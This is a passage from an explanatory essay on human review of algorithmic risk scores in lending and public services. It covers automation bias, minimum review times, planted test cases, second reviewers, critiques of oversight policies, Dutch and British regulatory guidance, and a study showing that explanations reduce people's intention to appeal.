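The evidence on time is more direct, since the pathologists relied more on the AI when they had a time limit. Experienced pathologists, and those who had been confident when working alone, relied on it less, but pathologists who felt confident while using the AI relied on it more. Asking reviewers whether they feel sure of their decisions is therefore a poor way to tell whether they are judging independently.

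A minimum time per case would rule out the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each denial. It can't ensure that reviewers use the time well, since they may spend ten minutes looking for facts that support the score. In the meal experiment, the 30-second wait came before the suggestion appeared, when people had nothing to agree with yet. A pause before reviewers see the score may be better than one after.

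### Written reasons and accountability

Organisations often ask for written reasons only when a reviewer overrides the score, which makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. If an override takes five minutes to justify and agreement takes one click, an officer with 60 cases a day has an obvious motive to agree. Requiring reasons for both would remove that motive, and might also make the officer notice when he has no reasons for his decision. This recommendation is based mainly on argument rather than on trials with risk scores.

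Requiring a written reason could easily fail if the screen already shows the model's main factors. The officer can copy "existing debts" into the box, and his reason will then look like independent support for the score when it only repeats it. The bank could instead ask him for something the model doesn't supply, such as the strongest fact in the customer's favour and why it was not enough. Buçinca and colleagues mention a similar technique from medicine, in which clinicians must explicitly rule out an alternative. Even then, a sincere answer may be inaccurate, as with the pilots who remembered warning signs that had never been there.

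Accountability reduced automation bias among students in an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, but it made no significant difference among professional pilots.

The students' result is hard to apply to lending because the experimenters knew the right answers, while a bank sees only how the loans it approves turn out. If the bank judges an officer by those outcomes, he is accountable for wrong approvals but not for wrong refusals, which gives him another reason to refuse when the model's score is unfavourable.

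### Planted errors and a second reviewer

An organisation can create cases with known right answers by planting errors of its own. Airport security services do this by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. A bank could create 50 imaginary applicants who should clearly get a loan, mark them red, and mix them into 1,000 real refusals. If a reviewer catches ten, her estimated detection rate is 20 per cent, though with so few planted cases her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 34 per cent. The estimate is still far more informative than her 97 per cent rate of agreement with the model.

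Planting errors may also keep the reviewer alert, because she finds something wrong more often. With a very accurate model, the earlier reviewer worked for almost seventeen hours for each error she found. With 50 planted errors among the 1,000 files, she would work for just under three hours per error found.

The planted errors must resemble real ones. If the bank plants only typing mistakes, it learns only how well the reviewer spots typing mistakes. She may also learn to recognise the imaginary applicants and catch the errors in their files without reading anyone else's more carefully. Planting errors is a sensible recommendation for risk scores, but the evidence for it comes from other kinds of work.

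The same is true of a second reviewer who doesn't know what the first one decided. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 20 of every 100 wrong refusals, independently of the other. Together they catch 36, because the second catches a fifth of the 80 that the first missed. If the second reviewer can see the first one's decision, she may agree with it without checking. Sharing the work doesn't help much by itself, since the students who watched the simulator's instruments in pairs made as many errors as those who flew alone.

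At least one of the reviewers should judge the file without the score. Hiding the first decision from the second reviewer isn't enough if both see the score, because a score that misleads one may well mislead the other. If they miss exactly the same cases, the total stays at 20. The bank also needs a rule for disagreements. It could send these cases to a third person or approve the loan. Approving would be cheaper but would let in some customers who default.

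### Can a rule requiring review make a bad tool acceptable?

These practices cost money, and an organisation that only has to show that a person was involved can avoid most of them. In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of governments' algorithms. He argued that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them, and that the policies also do harm by making faulty or controversial tools look legitimate. An agency can answer objections to a tool by promising that a person will catch its mistakes. If that person misses one, they may be blamed for it, although the agency chose the tool and the vendor built it.

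Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review and approve that justification. Under such a rule, Arkansas could not have cited the nurse's visit as a safeguard, because she had no power to change the result.

Green objects to using the promise of human review as an argument for adopting a tool. He does not propose to abolish review, so he can accept the most natural objection, that imperfect review is better than none. Idaho's reviewers often raised care budgets, and the people concerned would have lost money without them. But the state abolished the reviews and kept its faulty formula, which arguably supports Green's argument.

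An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports Green's doubts about what reviewers can do. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Their choices showed less gender bias with the fair AI, but their own prejudices still affected the results. In later interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and their answers suggested they needed guidance on when to override the advice.

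This evidence is more relevant to loan refusals than the experiments with beer reviews, because the participants worked in the fields concerned. It also shows a limit that better reviewers might not overcome. An officer cannot tell from one woman's high score whether the model treats women unfairly. That requires comparing many similar men and women, which is a task for the organisation rather than for the officer who signs the decision.

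### What the Dutch and British regulators ask for

The Dutch data protection authority published guidelines on human intervention in 2025. According to Digital Government, they give organisations examples and questions under five headings: people, technology, design, process and governance. Intervention should serve a practical purpose, not just a symbolic one. The breadth of the headings fits the evidence, since a well-trained officer may still miss errors if his screen is cluttered or his manager counts cases per hour. The questions can help a bank design a review, but the bank has to measure how many wrong scores its reviewers catch to know whether the design works.

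The British data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, spoke to a selection of employers and concluded that human involvement in their automated recruitment decisions needed to be more consistent, according to a summary by the law firm Dechert, *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026). The regulator then consulted until 29 May 2026 on draft guidance for automated decisions. The draft would have businesses thoroughly assess how much their staff contribute, and be cautious about letting a tool make the final decision instead of only analysing the candidate's data.

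The regulator also expects employers to test for bias regularly and to review the results every month. This testing compares many cases, which an individual reviewer can't do. The expectation doesn't depend on whether someone took a meaningful part in each decision, so an employer would have to test even if its recruiters read every file.

### Do explanations discourage appeals?

If a reviewer misses a wrong score, the refused person may still appeal. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from UCD Smurfit School, describes an experiment relevant to whether they will. Researchers at the school and at Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine losing a court case in which the court had used AI. Some participants were told how the AI worked, others were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation.

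Explanations raised people's average confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale. Their emotional confidence in it rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The average intention to appeal was 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an account of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with an account of how it had reached the recommendation.

A general description of the AI reduced the intention to appeal by 0.80 points, only slightly less than the 0.93-point reduction from the account of the recommendation, even though a general description doesn't show whether a court decided someone's own case correctly. People given the general description were rather like a benefits claimant who asks why an official refused him and is told only how she got her post and how careful she is.

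The researchers found that explanations built trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. They present this as a way for courts to strengthen confidence in AI-assisted rulings. Greater confidence may well be good when the ruling is right, because an appeal would waste the loser's time and money. But the participants couldn't check whether the imaginary ruling was right or the explanation true, so a false explanation that sounded just as plausible would presumably have reassured them too.

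An imagined court case is also quite different from a real loan refusal or a cut in home care, and an intention rated on a seven-point scale cannot be converted into a number of appeals. Still, the result is a reason for lenders and agencies to be careful about how they measure success. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and every appeal by a wrongly refused customer succeeds. The table compares three letters, using invented appeal rates.

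| What the letter contains | Appeals by the 100 wrongly refused | Appeals by the 900 rightly refused | Total appeals | Wrong refusals that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50 | 450 | 500 | 50 |
| A reassuring account of how the model works | 40 | 360 | 400 | 60 |
| The main reasons and the figures the model used | 80 | 270 | 350 | 20 |

The reassuring explanation and the detailed one both reduce the number of appeals. The reassuring one discourages everybody equally, so more wrong refusals go uncorrected. The detailed one discourages people who can see that the bank had its facts right, but encourages those who can see a mistake. A bank that counted only its appeals would regard both explanations as improvements. It should instead compare how often people appeal when the refusal was wrong and when it was right. It could estimate both rates by having someone re-examine a random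 sample of refusals, including those nobody appealed.

A false explanation can discourage a customer from appealing, and it can also misdirect the review if she does appeal. Suppose the officer mistypes a customer's rent as 1,900, and the letter gives "insufficient income" as the reason for the refusal. Her income is modest, so the reason seems fair and she may not appeal. If she does, she will probably send the bank her pay slips. The person reviewing the appeal will see from them that her income is modest and confirm the refusal without checking the rent.
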